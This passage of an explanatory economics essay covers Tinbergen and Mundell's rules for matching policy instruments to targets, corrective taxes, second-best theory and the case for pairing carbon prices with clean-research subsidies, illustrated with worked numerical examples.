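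Mundell's rule is to pair each policy with the target on which it has the most relative influence. Fiscal policy and the interest rate both affect spending, but the interest rate also affects capital flows, so it should be used to manage the foreign balance. Absolute strength doesn't matter. Even if a unit of grants brought 3,000 jobs and 3,000 homes, more of each than a unit of roads, the transport office should still target jobs, because roads bring two jobs for every home and grants only one. The right pairing can also change with circumstances. Whether to use the interest rate for the foreign balance, for example, depends on whether the exchange rate is fixed or floating.

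Mundell called this principle a "necessary companion" to Tinbergen's, which establishes that a solution exists but not that a given way of making policy will reach it. The principle is attractive in practice because a sound pairing requires only the relative influence of each instrument and a record of recent misses, whereas solving the equations requires every number in A. The drawback is the time spent off target, which is long if each correction takes a year to work.

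### When authorities want different things

So far, the two offices have agreed on how many jobs and homes the region should have. Authorities may also disagree about the value of a shared target, as when a finance ministry wants more output than the central bank does. Economists study such conflicts as policy games and look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would want to change its own instrument settings while the others keep theirs.

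The counting rule then applies to each player separately. A player controls its targets if it has as many independent instruments as targets. Suppose the transport ministry cares only about jobs and wants 7,000. The housing ministry wants 9,000 jobs and 4,000 homes, weighted equally, and has only grants. The equilibrium is 1 unit of roads and 5 of grants, which gives 7,000 jobs and 6,000 homes. Whenever the housing ministry pays more grants to create jobs, the transport ministry cuts road spending to remove them, so the housing ministry has no influence over jobs and ends up with 2,000 more homes than it wanted. If it stopped caring about jobs, it would get its 4,000 homes.

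*Policy Games, Policy Neutrality and Tinbergen Controllability Under Rational Expectations* (Di Bartolomeo, Hughes Hallett and Acocella, 2008) applies the rule to a central bank that sets the interest rate and a government that sets the budget.

| The central bank cares about | The government cares about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and output | Inflation and output, with different figures for both | Both players influence both targets |
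| Inflation only | Inflation and output | Inflation settles at the bank's figure; both players influence output |
| Inflation only | Output only | Each player reaches its own target |
| Inflation only | Inflation only, at a different figure | No equilibrium |

The economist Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that Tinbergen's method assumes households and firms do not change their behaviour in response to policy. Policy games meet this objection by treating private groups as players with their own targets and instruments. A trade union that sets wages and cares only about their purchasing power has one instrument for one target, so the central bank cannot move real wages. If the union also cares about stable prices, it has two targets for one instrument and loses that control, so monetary policy has an effect. Acocella and Di Bartolomeo show that comparing the number of instruments and targets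 explains results that earlier economists had derived one model at a time. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues prove that even when people form expectations about future policy, a single policymaker still needs as many independent instruments as targets in each period.

Two authorities that control the same target cannot both succeed if they want different values for it. If the transport ministry wants 7,000 jobs, the housing ministry wants 9,000, and neither cares about anything else, each can reach its figure whatever the other has done. Starting with no grants, the transport ministry spends 3.5 units on roads, the housing ministry adds 2 units of grants, transport cuts roads to 2.5, and housing raises grants to 4. This continues without end, with roads falling by one unit and grants rising by two in each round.

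Economists often restore an equilibrium by adding a cost for using each instrument. If each ministry's loss includes the square of its own spending, the ministries settle at about 1.7 units of roads and 2.8 of grants. The region then gets about 6,170 jobs, fewer than either ministry wanted. Acocella and colleagues advise modellers to include such costs only where the players really bear them, because a player with instrument costs cannot fully control its targets.

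When authorities share the same targets, their instruments can be counted together. Suppose both ministries want 7,000 jobs and 4,000 homes. Neither has enough instruments to reach both targets alone, but together they have two, and the only equilibrium is the exact solution of 3 units of roads and 1 of grants. Acocella and colleagues call such a group an implicit coalition because its members behave as one player without any formal agreement.

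An equilibrium between several authorities also requires that their instruments not outnumber their targets in total. Spare instruments are usually considered useful because a single government with two instruments for one jobs target can choose how to reach it. But if two ministries control those instruments and want different numbers of jobs, each will keep adjusting its own instrument to offset the other's. Even if they agree on 7,000 jobs, many combinations of roads and grants would produce that number, and someone has to choose one.

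In international payments, one country's surplus is another's deficit, so all countries' balances add up to zero, and setting all but one determines the last. If every country uses its own instrument to pursue an independent balance, there is one instrument too many and no equilibrium. Acocella and colleagues describe a solution in which one country voluntarily gives up its instrument, and warn that the alternative may be economic warfare. Even countries that agree on their goals need an international institution or a dominant country to coordinate their policies.

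## From targets to market failures

Tinbergen's rule starts from targets that somebody has already chosen. In the regional example, the targets are 7,000 jobs and 4,000 homes, and the equations work whether or not those numbers are sensible. Economists who study market failures look for choices that harm or benefit other people, measure the effect, and work out from it what policy should aim for. The claim that each market failure needs its own instrument comes from this work, much of which grew out of an argument about tariffs.

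### Correcting a distortion at its source

Around 1960, many economists thought that domestic market failures could justify restricting imports. In response, Jagdish Bhagwati and V. K. Ramaswami argued in a 1963 article that a country too small to affect world prices should correct a failure where it arises and keep trade free. In *Bhagwati and Ramaswami*, Panagariya (2006) credits the article with proving the older view wrong.

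Suppose a country can import bicycles at 100 euros each. Its own factories also make bicycles, and each one they make gives workers skills worth 20 euros to other firms. The factories earn nothing from this, so they make too few. If each extra euro they receive per bicycle raises their output by 1,000 bicycles a year, a subsidy of 20 euros per bicycle raises it by 20,000. These extra bicycles cost on average 10 euros more to make than to import, but each gives workers skills worth 20 euros to other firms, so the country gains 200,000 euros a year.

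A tariff of 20 euros raises the price at home to 120, and output rises by the same 20,000. But buyers also pay the higher price. If each extra euro deters 1,000 of them, 20,000 people who valued a bicycle at between 100 and 120 euros go without one, though the country could have bought it for 100. That loses 200,000 euros, which cancels the gain from the extra output. The best tariff is 10 euros, which brings a gain of 100,000, half of what the subsidy achieves. Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, call this use of tariffs "acupuncture with a fork".

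*The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare* (Bhagwati 1969) gave the general version. It ranks the remedies for each kind of distortion, meaning a gap between what a choice is worth to the chooser and what it is worth to the country. If the gap is in production, as with the bicycles, a production subsidy is best, a tariff does some good, and a tax or subsidy on consumption does none. If one industry pays higher wages than others for no good reason, an employment subsidy for that industry is best, and a tariff comes third. A tariff is best only when the distortion lies in trade itself, because the country buys or sells enough to move world prices.

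The ranking stays the same when there is no market failure and the government simply wants a certain level of output, perhaps for defence. If it wants an extra 20,000 domestically made bicycles and making them produces no learning, the subsidy wastes 200,000 euros and the tariff wastes 400,000. Meeting a target in Tinbergen's sense and correcting a market failure therefore call for the same approach, which is to act directly on the variable that needs to change. Economists call this the targeting principle.

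### The size of the correction

The gap also gives the size of the tax or subsidy. Suppose a factory burns x tons of coal a year, which brings it a benefit B(x) and costs it C(x). It keeps adding coal until the last ton brings in just what it costs:

B′(x) = C′(x)

The prime marks the change from one more ton. The smoke does harm D(x) to the neighbours, so the amount that is best for the factory and the neighbours together satisfies

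B′(x) = C′(x) + D′(x)

Economists call these the private and the social first-order conditions. They differ only by D′(x), the harm from the last ton. A tax of t per ton turns the factory's condition into B′(x) = C′(x) + t, so the factory chooses the best amount if t equals D′(x) at that amount. If each ton does more harm than the one before, a tax equal to the harm from today's last ton would be too high once the factory cut back.

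Most polluters make more than one choice. The owner picks the fuel, the furnace, the insulation and the working hours, z₁ to zₙ, and all of them affect emissions, e. If π is profit, the owner adjusts each choice until a small change no longer raises profit, so that ∂π/∂zᵢ = 0. The social conditions are

∂π/∂zᵢ = D′(e) × ∂e/∂zᵢ

with one equation for each choice. Every equation contains the same D′(e). If the government charges D′(e) for each unit of emissions, the owner bears the full cost of any change, and one price corrects all n decisions. The government does not even need a list of them.

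Once that price is in place, other taxes have nothing left to correct. Costinot and Werning derive the best tariff on a good whose import affects some harmful activity that the government already taxes at rate t:

tariff = (harm per unit of the activity − t) × change in the activity per unit imported

Suppose each extra sack of imported fertiliser puts 2 kilograms of nitrate into rivers, and each kilogram does 5 euros of harm. With no charge on nitrate, the best tariff is 10 euros a sack. With a charge of 3 euros a kilogram, the best tariff falls to 4 euros a sack, and with a charge of 5 euros, equal to the harm, it is zero.

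It is less obvious that the principle holds when governments also tax to raise money. Agnar Sandmo showed in 1975 that a harmful effect changes the tax formula only for the good that causes it, a result that Avinash Dixit later treated as one case of targeting. *A Note on Optimal Taxation in the Presence of Externalities* extends this result by showing that, if the government can tax the harm directly, the best taxes are the corrective ones plus the best taxes for a related problem without the harm. *Is There a Principle of Targeting in Environmental Taxation?* disputes the importance of this result, because the separation breaks down once one solves for the cost of raising public funds. That seems right about the tax rates, since a government that collects money from polluters can cut other taxes, but it isn't much of a reason to put the corrective tax on anything other than the pollution.

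### Counting the effects that can move independently

A government can find how many instruments it needs by counting the unpriced effects that people's choices can change independently of one another. Counting distorted decisions will not give this number if one price can correct many of them, and neither will counting harms.

In a simple example, a furnace emits carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide in fixed proportion. The carbon dioxide from a ton of coal does 30 euros of harm, and the sulphur dioxide does 20. If owners can only change how much coal they burn, one tax of 50 euros a ton is enough. The government could instead charge 30 euros for the carbon and 20 for the sulphur, or collect all 50 on either gas alone, but the owner would still pay 50 euros in tax for each ton.

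Now someone invents a scrubber that removes all the sulphur, and nothing else, for 8 euros per ton of coal. It is worth having, because it prevents 20 euros of harm. With a scrubber, a ton of coal costs society 8 euros for the scrubbing and 30 for the carbon, or 38 in total, on top of the price of the coal. No single charge gets owners to that result:

| Charge per ton of coal | Does the owner fit a scrubber? | Extra cost to the owner | Extra cost to society |
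|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on the coal | No | 50 | 50 |
| 50 on the carbon | No | 50 | 50 |
| 50 on the sulphur | Yes | 8 | 38 |
| 30 on the carbon, 20 on the sulphur | Yes | 38 | 38 |

If the tax is on coal, nobody buys a scrubber, because it would not reduce the owner's bill. If the tax is on sulphur, everybody buys one and the tax raises nothing, but owners burn far too much coal because carbon is untaxed. A mixture of instruments, such as a carbon tax of 30 and a law requiring scrubbers, would also work.

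The rank condition applies here too. Burning a ton of coal changes carbon and sulphur emissions by (1, 1), and scrubbing it changes them by (0, −1). The scrubber added a second independent direction, so the two emissions no longer have to move together. A tax on total harm that put both charges on one bill would still count as two instruments, because someone would have to measure two gases and set two rates.

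The test depends on which changes are worth making as well as which are possible. If the scrubber cost 25 euros a ton, the best outcome would include no scrubbers, and the single tax of 50 would again be enough. The number of instruments needed can therefore rise as technology gets cheaper. It can also be higher than it looks, because a remedy for one harm may add to another. *Price versus Quantity versus Hybrid Regulation in the Presence of Co-pollutants* mentions biofuels, which can cut carbon emissions but increase water pollution from farm runoff.

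Counting market failures by their textbook names can mislead too. Suppose that on the ferry with no competitor, each passenger adds 2 euros in fuel costs and 4 euros of harm from fumes. At a fare of 20 euros it carries 18 people, and each euro off the fare brings one more. Monopoly and pollution are two market failures, but here only the number of passengers can change. One rule limiting the fare to 6 euros, the full cost of carrying one more person, corrects both. If the owner could switch to a clean fuel for an extra euro per passenger, the fare limit would no longer be enough, because it would give the owner no reason to switch. AI policy faces the same question of whether developers can change one danger without changing another.

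One price works for many decisions only if a unit of the effect does the same harm wherever it comes from. This is true of a ton of carbon dioxide but not of a litre of diesel, which does more harm in a crowded street than on an empty road, though a fuel tax charges the same in both places. Gauthier and Henriet (2023) contrast global harms, where the targeting principle puts the whole correction on the good that causes the harm, with local harms, where the correction can be spread across the tax system, for instance through lower taxes on public transport.

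### When one correction is out of reach

Suppose the government cannot limit the ferry's fare but taxes the fumes at 4 euros a passenger, as the targeting principle seems to advise. With the old fuel, the ferry's most profitable fare rises from 20 to 22 euros and two people stay at home. Each valued the crossing at about 21 euros, and carrying each of them would have cost society 6, so the tax makes society worse off by 30 euros per crossing. It does harm because the monopoly was already keeping too many people off the ferry. But if the clean fuel is available, the owner buys it to escape the tax, the fare rises by only 50 cents, the fumes disappear, and society gains about 45 euros per crossing.

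Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster generalized the point in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If one condition for the best outcome cannot hold, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. In *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, Gradoz (2025) recounts Lancaster's own illustration, an economy with a competitive industry, a monopoly that nobody could change and another monopoly under regulation. The regulator should generally set the regulated monopoly's price above marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Bhagwati similarly proposed that reducing one distortion may do harm while another remains.

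In *Generality Versus Context Specificity*, Lipsey gives an example with three goods that matter equally to consumers. One carries a 10 percent tax that nobody can remove. If the third good is untaxed, the best tax on the second is 4.8 percent, because this tax reduces the price distortion between the first two goods but creates one between the second and third. Abolishing the second tax would remove that distortion but make people worse off, unless its rate was about 9.8 percent or more.

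The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defended the simple rules. Policymakers often don't know in which direction to depart from them, and Ng argued that they should then follow the rules anyway, since a step in the wrong direction loses more than a step in the right direction gains. Lipsey replies that the same reasoning applies to a small step away from any starting point, so it supports leaving every tax at its current level. This reply seems decisive, but Lipsey thinks economists can still answer narrower questions, such as which policy achieves a given cut in pollution at the lowest cost.

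Second-best reasoning can also justify more instruments than the test requires. In *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, Bennear and Stavins (2007) argue that this can happen when a government can correct only some of several market failures at a time, or when it faces constraints, often political, that it cannot remove. Suppose a parliament will accept a carbon tax of only 10 euros a ton when each ton does 30 euros of harm. A subsidy of 60 euros for insulation that saves three tons would make up the missing 20 euros a ton for that one decision, but heating, driving and steelmaking would each need its own measure. Bennear and Stavins add that this does not justify every mixture of policies that governments use.

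A missing instrument may justify only limited use of another in its place. Costinot and Werning consider a government that can redistribute income only through an income tax, which cannot precisely target the workers who lose from imports. A tariff can then help in principle. Using estimates of how Chinese imports affected American wages, they calculate that the best tariff for this purpose is 0.07 percent.

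### What an extra instrument costs

Two charges cost more to run than one. Say a small furnace burns 100 tons of coal a year. Replacing the coal tax with separate charges saves society 12 euros a ton, or 1,200 a year, so the switch is not worthwhile if measuring the sulphur at the chimney costs 2,000. A yearly inspection of the scrubber might cost 200, in which case a rule requiring one is the better second instrument. In a review of mixed policies for a single pollution problem, Lehmann gives two reasons for combining instruments. One is transaction costs like these, and the other is that failures can reinforce each other.

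Governments often tax something near the harm, such as petrol instead of exhaust fumes, because the harm itself is hard to measure. The title of Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (1999), *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry is not a Tax on Pollution*, states the drawback. A tax on electricity makes people use less of it but gives power stations no reason to fit scrubbers.

A different worry is that governments will set the instruments badly. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, observe that thirty years of American practice differed strikingly from what economists recommended. Each new instrument also gives interest groups something else to lobby over. This is a good argument for simple instruments, and sometimes for doing nothing. It is a weaker argument for using one instrument on two independent effects, because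 the coal tax of 50 leaves the sulphur in the air even if officials set it honestly.

del Rio and Howlett (2013), in *Beyond the “Tinbergen Rule” in Policy Design*, object to the rule itself. They understand it as advice to use one tool per goal, and conclude that it has little use outside the simplest cases. Real policies usually serve several goals, often across several levels of government, and new measures pile up on old ones without any overall design. Much of this criticism lands on the one-to-one version, which Tinbergen regarded as an exception. The independence test sets only a minimum. But del Rio and Howlett are right that a count says little about how instruments interact. Two of them together may do more than the sum of their separate effects, or less than one would do alone.

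### A subsidy under a binding cap

Under an emissions cap, a further instrument can add nothing. The government issues a fixed number of tradable permits, and firms need one for each ton they emit. Suppose a country's firms would emit 160 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, and the government issues permits for 100 million. Power companies can cut emissions by replacing coal with wind. The cost of cutting each additional ton starts near zero and rises by 1 euro for every million tons cut. For factories, it rises twice as fast. The permit price settles at 40 euros, with power companies cutting 40 million tons and factories 20 million.

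Now the government also pays power companies 15 euros for each ton that wind power saves. The companies cut 45 million tons, need fewer permits, and the permit price falls to 30 euros. At that price factories cut only 15 million tons. The number of permits has not changed, so emissions are still 100 million tons. The cuts now cost 1,237.5 million euros instead of 1,200 million, because power companies make cuts costing up to 45 euros a ton while factories skip cuts that would have cost between 30 and 40.

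The subsidy's zero in the emissions row of the matrix of effects holds only while the cap binds. A subsidy above 60 euros a ton would push the permit price to zero and emissions below 100 million tons. Emissions could also fall if the government withdrew permits as the price fell. Under a carbon tax of 40 euros instead of a cap, the 15-euro subsidy would cut emissions by a further 15 million tons. But if 40 euros is the true harm, avoiding those tons would cost more than the damage they would have done.

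So the subsidy is worth paying for only if it corrects a market failure other than emissions. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) argue in *A Tale of Two Market Failures* that there is one in the development and spread of new technology.

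## Why emissions pricing is paired with research support

A firm that invents a cheaper solar cell rarely keeps the whole benefit. Competitors take the cell apart and learn from it, patents protect only part of the idea, and customers usually pay less for the cell than it is worth to them. Economists call the benefit that goes to people who did not pay for the research a knowledge spillover. Firms do too little research because they are not paid for this benefit, just as they burn too much coal because they do not pay for the harm the smoke causes. Both problems affect clean technology, which is why Jaffe and colleagues describe it as "doubly underprovided".

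Suppose a new cell would save power companies 12 million euros in running costs and prevent 18 million euros of damage from carbon dioxide, and its inventor keeps half of whatever the power companies save. With no price on carbon, the inventor earns 6 million. With a carbon price equal to the damage, the cell also saves the power companies 18 million in charges, so the inventor earns 15 million. If the research costs 10 million, the carbon price alone makes it worthwhile for the inventor. If it costs 20 million, the inventor will not go ahead even with the carbon price, although society would gain 10 million. A research grant of a little over 5 million would then make the project profitable, but without a carbon price the grant would have to exceed 14 million.

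Competition can also push firms to do too much research. A firm that improves its product may take customers from rivals, and this shift in business benefits the firm but not society. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge this effect but cite evidence that spillovers outweigh it, because research earns society a much higher return than it earns the firms that pay for it. That evidence is about research on average, and the balance could be different in an industry where firms gain from research mostly by taking business from rivals.

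Jaffe and colleagues conclude that the best policy probably includes both a price on emissions and direct support for innovation. They consider the price more important, and warn that technology policy can be costly when governments use it in place of emissions policy. A tax credit for efficient cars, for example, gives nobody a reason to drive less, and much of the money may go to people who would have bought an efficient car anyway. Governments are still drawn to subsidies because a few recipients gain a lot while the cost is spread over all taxpayers.

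Stavins repeated the warning in an essay for the environmental news site Grist. Three American think tanks had proposed spending up to 25 billion dollars a year on energy innovation, and Stavins objected that they presented this as an adequate replacement for a carbon price. He wrote, "Two market failures require the use of two policy instruments." This is too strong as a general principle, since one limit on the ferry's fare could correct both monopoly and pollution. Whether it holds for clean technology depends on whether firms can change their research and their emissions separately.

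### A model with two choices

The following model is an original illustration with convenient numbers, not a published result. Firms choose how much to cut emissions, a, and how much research to do, r. Society's gain is

welfare = 10a + ar − a²/2 − r²

Each unit of emissions that firms cut, or abate, prevents damage worth 10. Without research, abating a units costs a²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before, and r units of research cost r². Each unit of research lowers the cost of every unit of abatement by 1, so research saves ar in total and is worth more when firms abate more.

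The government can charge a tax of t per unit of emissions and pay a subsidy of s per unit of research. Firms cut emissions until the last unit costs as much as it saves them. They capture only half the value of their research, so they do research until half its value plus the subsidy equals its cost:

a = t + r

0.5a + s = 2r

With no policy, both a and r are zero. Nobody has a reason to cut emissions, so nobody has a reason to look for cheaper ways of doing it. Solving the two equations for other policies gives these results:

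| Policy | Abatement | Research | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best subsidy alone, 15 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Tax equal to the damage, 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 | 77.8 |
| Best tax alone, 12 | 16 | 4 | 80 |
| Tax of 10 and subsidy of 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

No other combination of abatement and research does better than 100. The best outcome has two units of abatement for each unit of research. The tax alone produces four and the subsidy alone produces one, so neither can reach it alone. The two together can, because they change abatement and research in different proportions, as the rank condition requires.

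A research subsidy alone, set at its best rate, brings research to the right level, but firms cut emissions by only half as much as they should. They adopt the cheaper methods that research provides and then stop, because further cuts save them nothing. If a tax is the only policy, the best rate is 12, which is higher than the damage from each unit of emissions. The higher rate leads firms to do more research, but still far less than the best level, and the last units of abatement cost more than the damage they prevent. This is a second-best policy, and raising the tax from 10 to 12 recovers only about a tenth of the welfare lost by not having the subsidy.

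If firms captured the whole value of their research, the second equation would be a + s = 2r. A tax of 10 would then produce 20 units of abatement and 10 of research with no subsidy, and welfare would be 100. Firms would still make two decisions, but only one would have an unpriced effect.

More generally, if firms capture a share k of the value of research, the best tax alone achieves

welfare = 100 / (1 + (1 − k)²)

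An emissions price alone achieves 99 percent of the gain possible with both instruments when firms capture 90 percent of the returns to their research, 80 percent when they capture half, and 64 percent when they capture a quarter. A small spillover therefore makes a second instrument necessary in principle but hardly worth running.

### Research that builds on earlier research

In this model firms choose once. In reality, today's research also affects which research will be profitable later, a process studied in models of directed technical change. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents the standard climate version. In its model, the economy produces output from a clean input and a dirty one, such as wind power and coal power, and each input needs its own machines. Scientists choose in every period which kind of machine to work on.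 A successful scientist improves an existing machine and earns the profits from it for one period, after which others build on it.

Research is more profitable when it improves machines that are already good or that have a large market, and both effects usually favour the more advanced technology. Prices favour the less advanced technology, because its output is scarcer and sells for more. When clean and dirty inputs can easily replace each other, the first two effects outweigh the price effect. Fossil fuel technology starts ahead, so all the scientists work on it, its lead grows, and clean machines never improve. Without intervention, pollution eventually damages the environment beyond recovery.

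With one convenient choice of the model's parameters, the profits from clean and dirty research are proportional to the quality of the corresponding machines. Suppose dirty machines are twice as good as clean ones, and a year of research improves whichever machines the scientists work on by 2 percent. A subsidy slightly larger than the profits from clean research more than doubles the reward for doing it, so all the scientists switch. After 35 years, clean machines have caught up and the government can end the subsidy, because clean research is now more profitable. If the government waits ten years before starting, dirty machines are by then about 2.4 times as good, so the subsidy has to start at about 144 percent of the profits from clean research, and catching up takes 45 years.

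The research subsidy can be temporary. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the carbon tax can be too, if clean inputs are close enough substitutes for dirty ones. With weaker substitution, research still switches to clean machines, but a growing economy keeps using more of the dirty input, so some policy has to be permanent. If the two inputs can only be used together, the economy has to stop growing to avoid environmental disaster. Acemoglu and colleagues think close substitution is the realistic case, since wind power can replace coal power once people can store and transport it efficiently.

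They argue for two instruments because coal plants keep running while clean technology catches up, and a research subsidy doesn't cut those plants' emissions in the meantime. A carbon tax does, and it also discourages dirty research by shrinking the market for dirty technology. But if the tax has to redirect research by itself, it generally has to be higher, and people give up more consumption today than the damage from current emissions justifies. The same reasoning explains the tax of 12 in the simpler model.

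In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each machine has a single seller, who charges too much, so the best policy includes a third instrument, a subsidy for using machines. If dirty production also uses up a fuel such as oil, and nobody owns the stock, the best policy adds a tax on the fuel as well. Economists get the familiar pair of a carbon tax and a research subsidy by setting these other market failures aside.

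### How much each instrument achieves alone

In most models, the best policy combines an emissions tax with a research subsidy, but the models differ widely on which one a government should keep if it can have only one. *To Everything There Is a Season* (Hart 2019) finds that a government achieves 36 percent of the possible benefits if it cannot tax emissions and 91 percent if it cannot subsidise research. *Innovation-Led Transitions in Energy Supply* (Lemoine 2017) finds nearly the reverse. In a 2020 revision of that paper, the best emissions tax alone provides 40 to 60 percent of the benefit of the best research subsidy alone, and adding a tax to the subsidy raises the value of policy by 15 to 20 percent.

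The difference comes mainly from how easily research can change which fuels people use. In Hart's model, as Lemoine describes it, an economy without policy moves away from fossil fuels only as they run out, and research subsidies have difficulty changing fuel use. In Lemoine's model, technology can drive the change, as the steam engine did when Britain moved from wood to coal. Machines and fuel work together in this model, so better machines make machine services much cheaper. At some point scientists gain by leaving the dominant technology to work on another. Coal then gives way to gas and gas to renewables without any policy, though too slowly to prevent dangerous warming, and a research subsidy makes the switch to renewables happen sooner.

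Lemoine also shows that the ranking can change easily. If governments do nothing for another 50 years, the tax alone becomes up to 50 percent more valuable than the subsidy alone. The tax also does better if warming turns out to be especially costly, because a subsidy cuts fuel use too slowly. Wiskich's *A carbon tax versus clean subsidies* compares the instruments under several sets of assumptions and finds that the carbon tax performs better under most of them, but that after 2050 each instrument performs better under some. These results make any fixed ranking hard to defend, though they give a government that has delayed for a long time good reason to start with the tax.

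A second policy instrument adds little when it has no separate market failure to correct. In *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), which models an economy without a research failure, a carbon price alone raises welfare by the equivalent of a 1.7073 percent increase in consumption. Adding a renewable energy subsidy raises the gain to 1.7092 percent. The subsidy alone yields 1.11 percent, so it is a fair substitute for a missing carbon price but adds almost nothing when one is in place. The model omits directed technical change, which could widen the differences between instruments, according to the paper.

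### Clean research or all research

Knowledge spillovers exist in every field. Other firms learn from a new drug or a new kind of engine just as they learn from a new solar cell. A government could therefore correct this market failure with a tax credit for all research and rely on the carbon price to steer some of that research towards clean technology. Economists disagree about whether clean research deserves support of its own.

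In *Designing a Friendly Space for Technological Change to Slow Global Warming*, the economist William Nordhaus (2008) argues that green research mostly does not need special support once emissions are priced correctly. He distinguishes "green" innovation, which reduces pollution, from "white" innovation in products that do no particular harm. With the right emissions price, green and white inventors earn the same share of the social value of their inventions. Both may still earn too little, but green inventors are at no extra disadvantage. Nordhaus doubts that governments that have not solved the spillover problem in general would solve it for global warming. He also argues against setting the carbon price above the damage from emissions to encourage invention.

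Nordhaus's other objection is that clean research may draw talented people away from other research. He calls this the "John von Neumann problem", after the mathematician whose work shaped physics, computing and economics. In the model with a tax and a subsidy, suppose each unit of clean research displaces other work whose spillovers would have been worth 4. The best tax is still 10, but the best subsidy falls from 10 to 4, and research falls from 10 to 6. If the lost spillovers were worth 6.7, the best subsidy would be zero, leaving only a tax equal to the damage, as Nordhaus recommends.

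Jaffe and colleagues accept that the case for supporting clean technology in particular depends on how the spillovers of clean research compare with those of the research it displaces, which is very hard to measure. They also note that the number of trained scientists can't grow quickly, so part of any sudden increase in funding goes to higher salaries. For this reason they suggest paying for training as well. They still defend such support, partly because a clean environment is a public good, so the government is in effect the customer, as it is for defence equipment.

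Another reason for research support is that carbon prices can change before an invention reaches the market. An inventor starting work today on a cell that will sell in fifteen years needs to know the carbon price at that time. A government can announce that price, but inventors know that a later government can cancel it. A research grant gives the inventor money now. This does not weaken the case for a carbon price today, but even a government with the right price may have to pay for some clean research directly.

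Public support for energy research has a mixed record. Jaffe and colleagues cite one study that found enormous waste in American breeder reactor and synthetic fuel programmes in the 1970s, and another that found significant benefits from solar cell research in the same years. A US National Research Council review found that only a handful of federal energy research programmes were highly valuable, but that those few justified the cost of all of them. The successful programmes tended to involve many firms rather than a single contractor.

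#### Knowledge that crosses between fields

Directed technical change offers a different reason to favour clean research. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each clean invention improves later clean inventions, but a patent that lasts one period does not reward the inventor for those improvements. Because clean technology has a larger future role than dirty technology, clean research has larger unrewarded benefits and deserves special support even when the carbon price is right. This argument assumes that clean inventions build only on earlier clean inventions.

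Donald (2025), in *Spillovers and the Direction of Innovation*, allows for knowledge to cross between fields, so a less advanced technology can catch up by drawing on knowledge from other fields. For example, Tesla's engineers built their first prototype by replacing a petrol car's engine with batteries, and the Bell Labs researchers who invented the modern solar cell drew on earlier work on semiconductors. Donald uses citations in American patents to estimate how much knowledge crosses between fields, and finds enough to keep fossil technology from locking out its rivals in both transport and electricity.

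Donald's formula for the best research subsidy has two parts. The first is the value of the knowledge that a technology passes on to its own field and to others. The second is the gap between the damage from carbon and the carbon price, multiplied by the research's effect on emissions. When the carbon price equals the damage, the gap is zero, so the subsidy depends only on the first part and clean research gets no extra support for being clean.

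The model with a tax and a subsidy has the same structure. Each extra unit of research leads firms to cut one more unit of emissions, so the best subsidy for a given tax is

s = 0.5a + (10 − t)

With a tax of 10, the best subsidy is 10, all of it for spillovers. If parliament will accept a tax of only 5, abatement is 15 and the best subsidy is 12.5, of which 7.5 is for spillovers and 5 makes up for the missing half of the tax. Welfare is then 87.5. With no tax, the best subsidy is 15, and two thirds of it makes up for the missing tax.

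Donald expresses research subsidies as a percentage of the gap between social and private returns that is common to all research. If knowledge stayed within each field, the best clean subsidies would start at 347.5 percent of that gap for transport and 210.4 percent for electricity, then fall over a century. With the estimated flows of knowledge between fields and the right carbon price, they average only 38.4 percent for transport and 66 percent for electricity over the same century. Research in other fields is also worth supporting, because some of its discoveries will later help clean technology.

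If the carbon price is only a tenth of the damage, the best clean subsidies rise by about 20 to 30 percent of the shared gap. The welfare loss is small, because even a low price that grows over time eventually drives dirty technology out of use. The loss is far greater with no price at all, because better clean technology makes the whole economy more productive, which increases demand for energy, and because the government has to shut down dirty research and lose the knowledge it would have passed on. Donald concludes that clean subsidies alone are not a viable way to end emissions, which supports the warning of Jaffe and colleagues through different reasoning.

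The change could still be slow. Donald also simulates a carbon price of 51 dollars a ton with a 30 percent credit for clean innovation. Clean technology gains a great deal on dirty technology in the long run, but covering half the distance takes 83 years in transport and 97 years in electricity. The results also depend on patent citations being a good measure of how knowledge spreads. Donald's model correctly predicts the progress of clean technology in the 2010s, whereas the version without knowledge flows between fields wrongly predicts that fossil technology would become more entrenched.

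### Failures beyond the first two

*Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004) describes several reasons besides pollution and knowledge spillovers why people develop and use too little clean technology. Manufacturers' costs fall as they gain experience (learning by doing), and some of what they learn reaches their competitors for free. Early buyers show everyone else whether a product works. Drivers won't buy a car that runs on a new fuel until there are filling stations for it, and nobody will build the stations until there are cars to use them.

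Poor information also discourages investment in new and efficient technology. An inventor knows more than investors do about whether an idea will work, so investors demand a higher return for the risk. A landlord chooses the boiler while the tenant pays for the gas, and a tenant who cannot judge a boiler's efficiency will not pay more rent for a good one. A carbon price raises the tenant's bill but does not change the landlord's choice. Jaffe and colleagues report that American firms that were offered free energy audits carried out only about half of the recommended projects, so lack of information cannot fully explain why firms pass up such projects.

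*The Economics of Climate Innovation*, a survey by Dugoua and Moscona (2025), groups the market failures under five headings: unpriced environmental damage, knowledge spillovers, difficulty in raising finance, dependence on past choices and the coordination problems it brings, and consumers' lack of information. According to the Hamilton Project (2019), proving a new energy technology at commercial scale takes hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small firms out even with a sufficient carbon price. *Innovation Market Failures and the Design of New Climate Policy Instruments*, by Armitage, Bakhtian and Jaffe, matches newer instruments that governments have introduced, including loan guarantees, green banks and demonstration projects, to the failures they are meant to correct.

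The number two is therefore a modelling choice. Five headings do not necessarily call for five instruments, either. For each failure, a government has to ask whether some worthwhile decision would still be distorted once the other corrections were in place. The landlord's choice of boiler clearly would be, because neither a carbon tax nor a research grant affects it.

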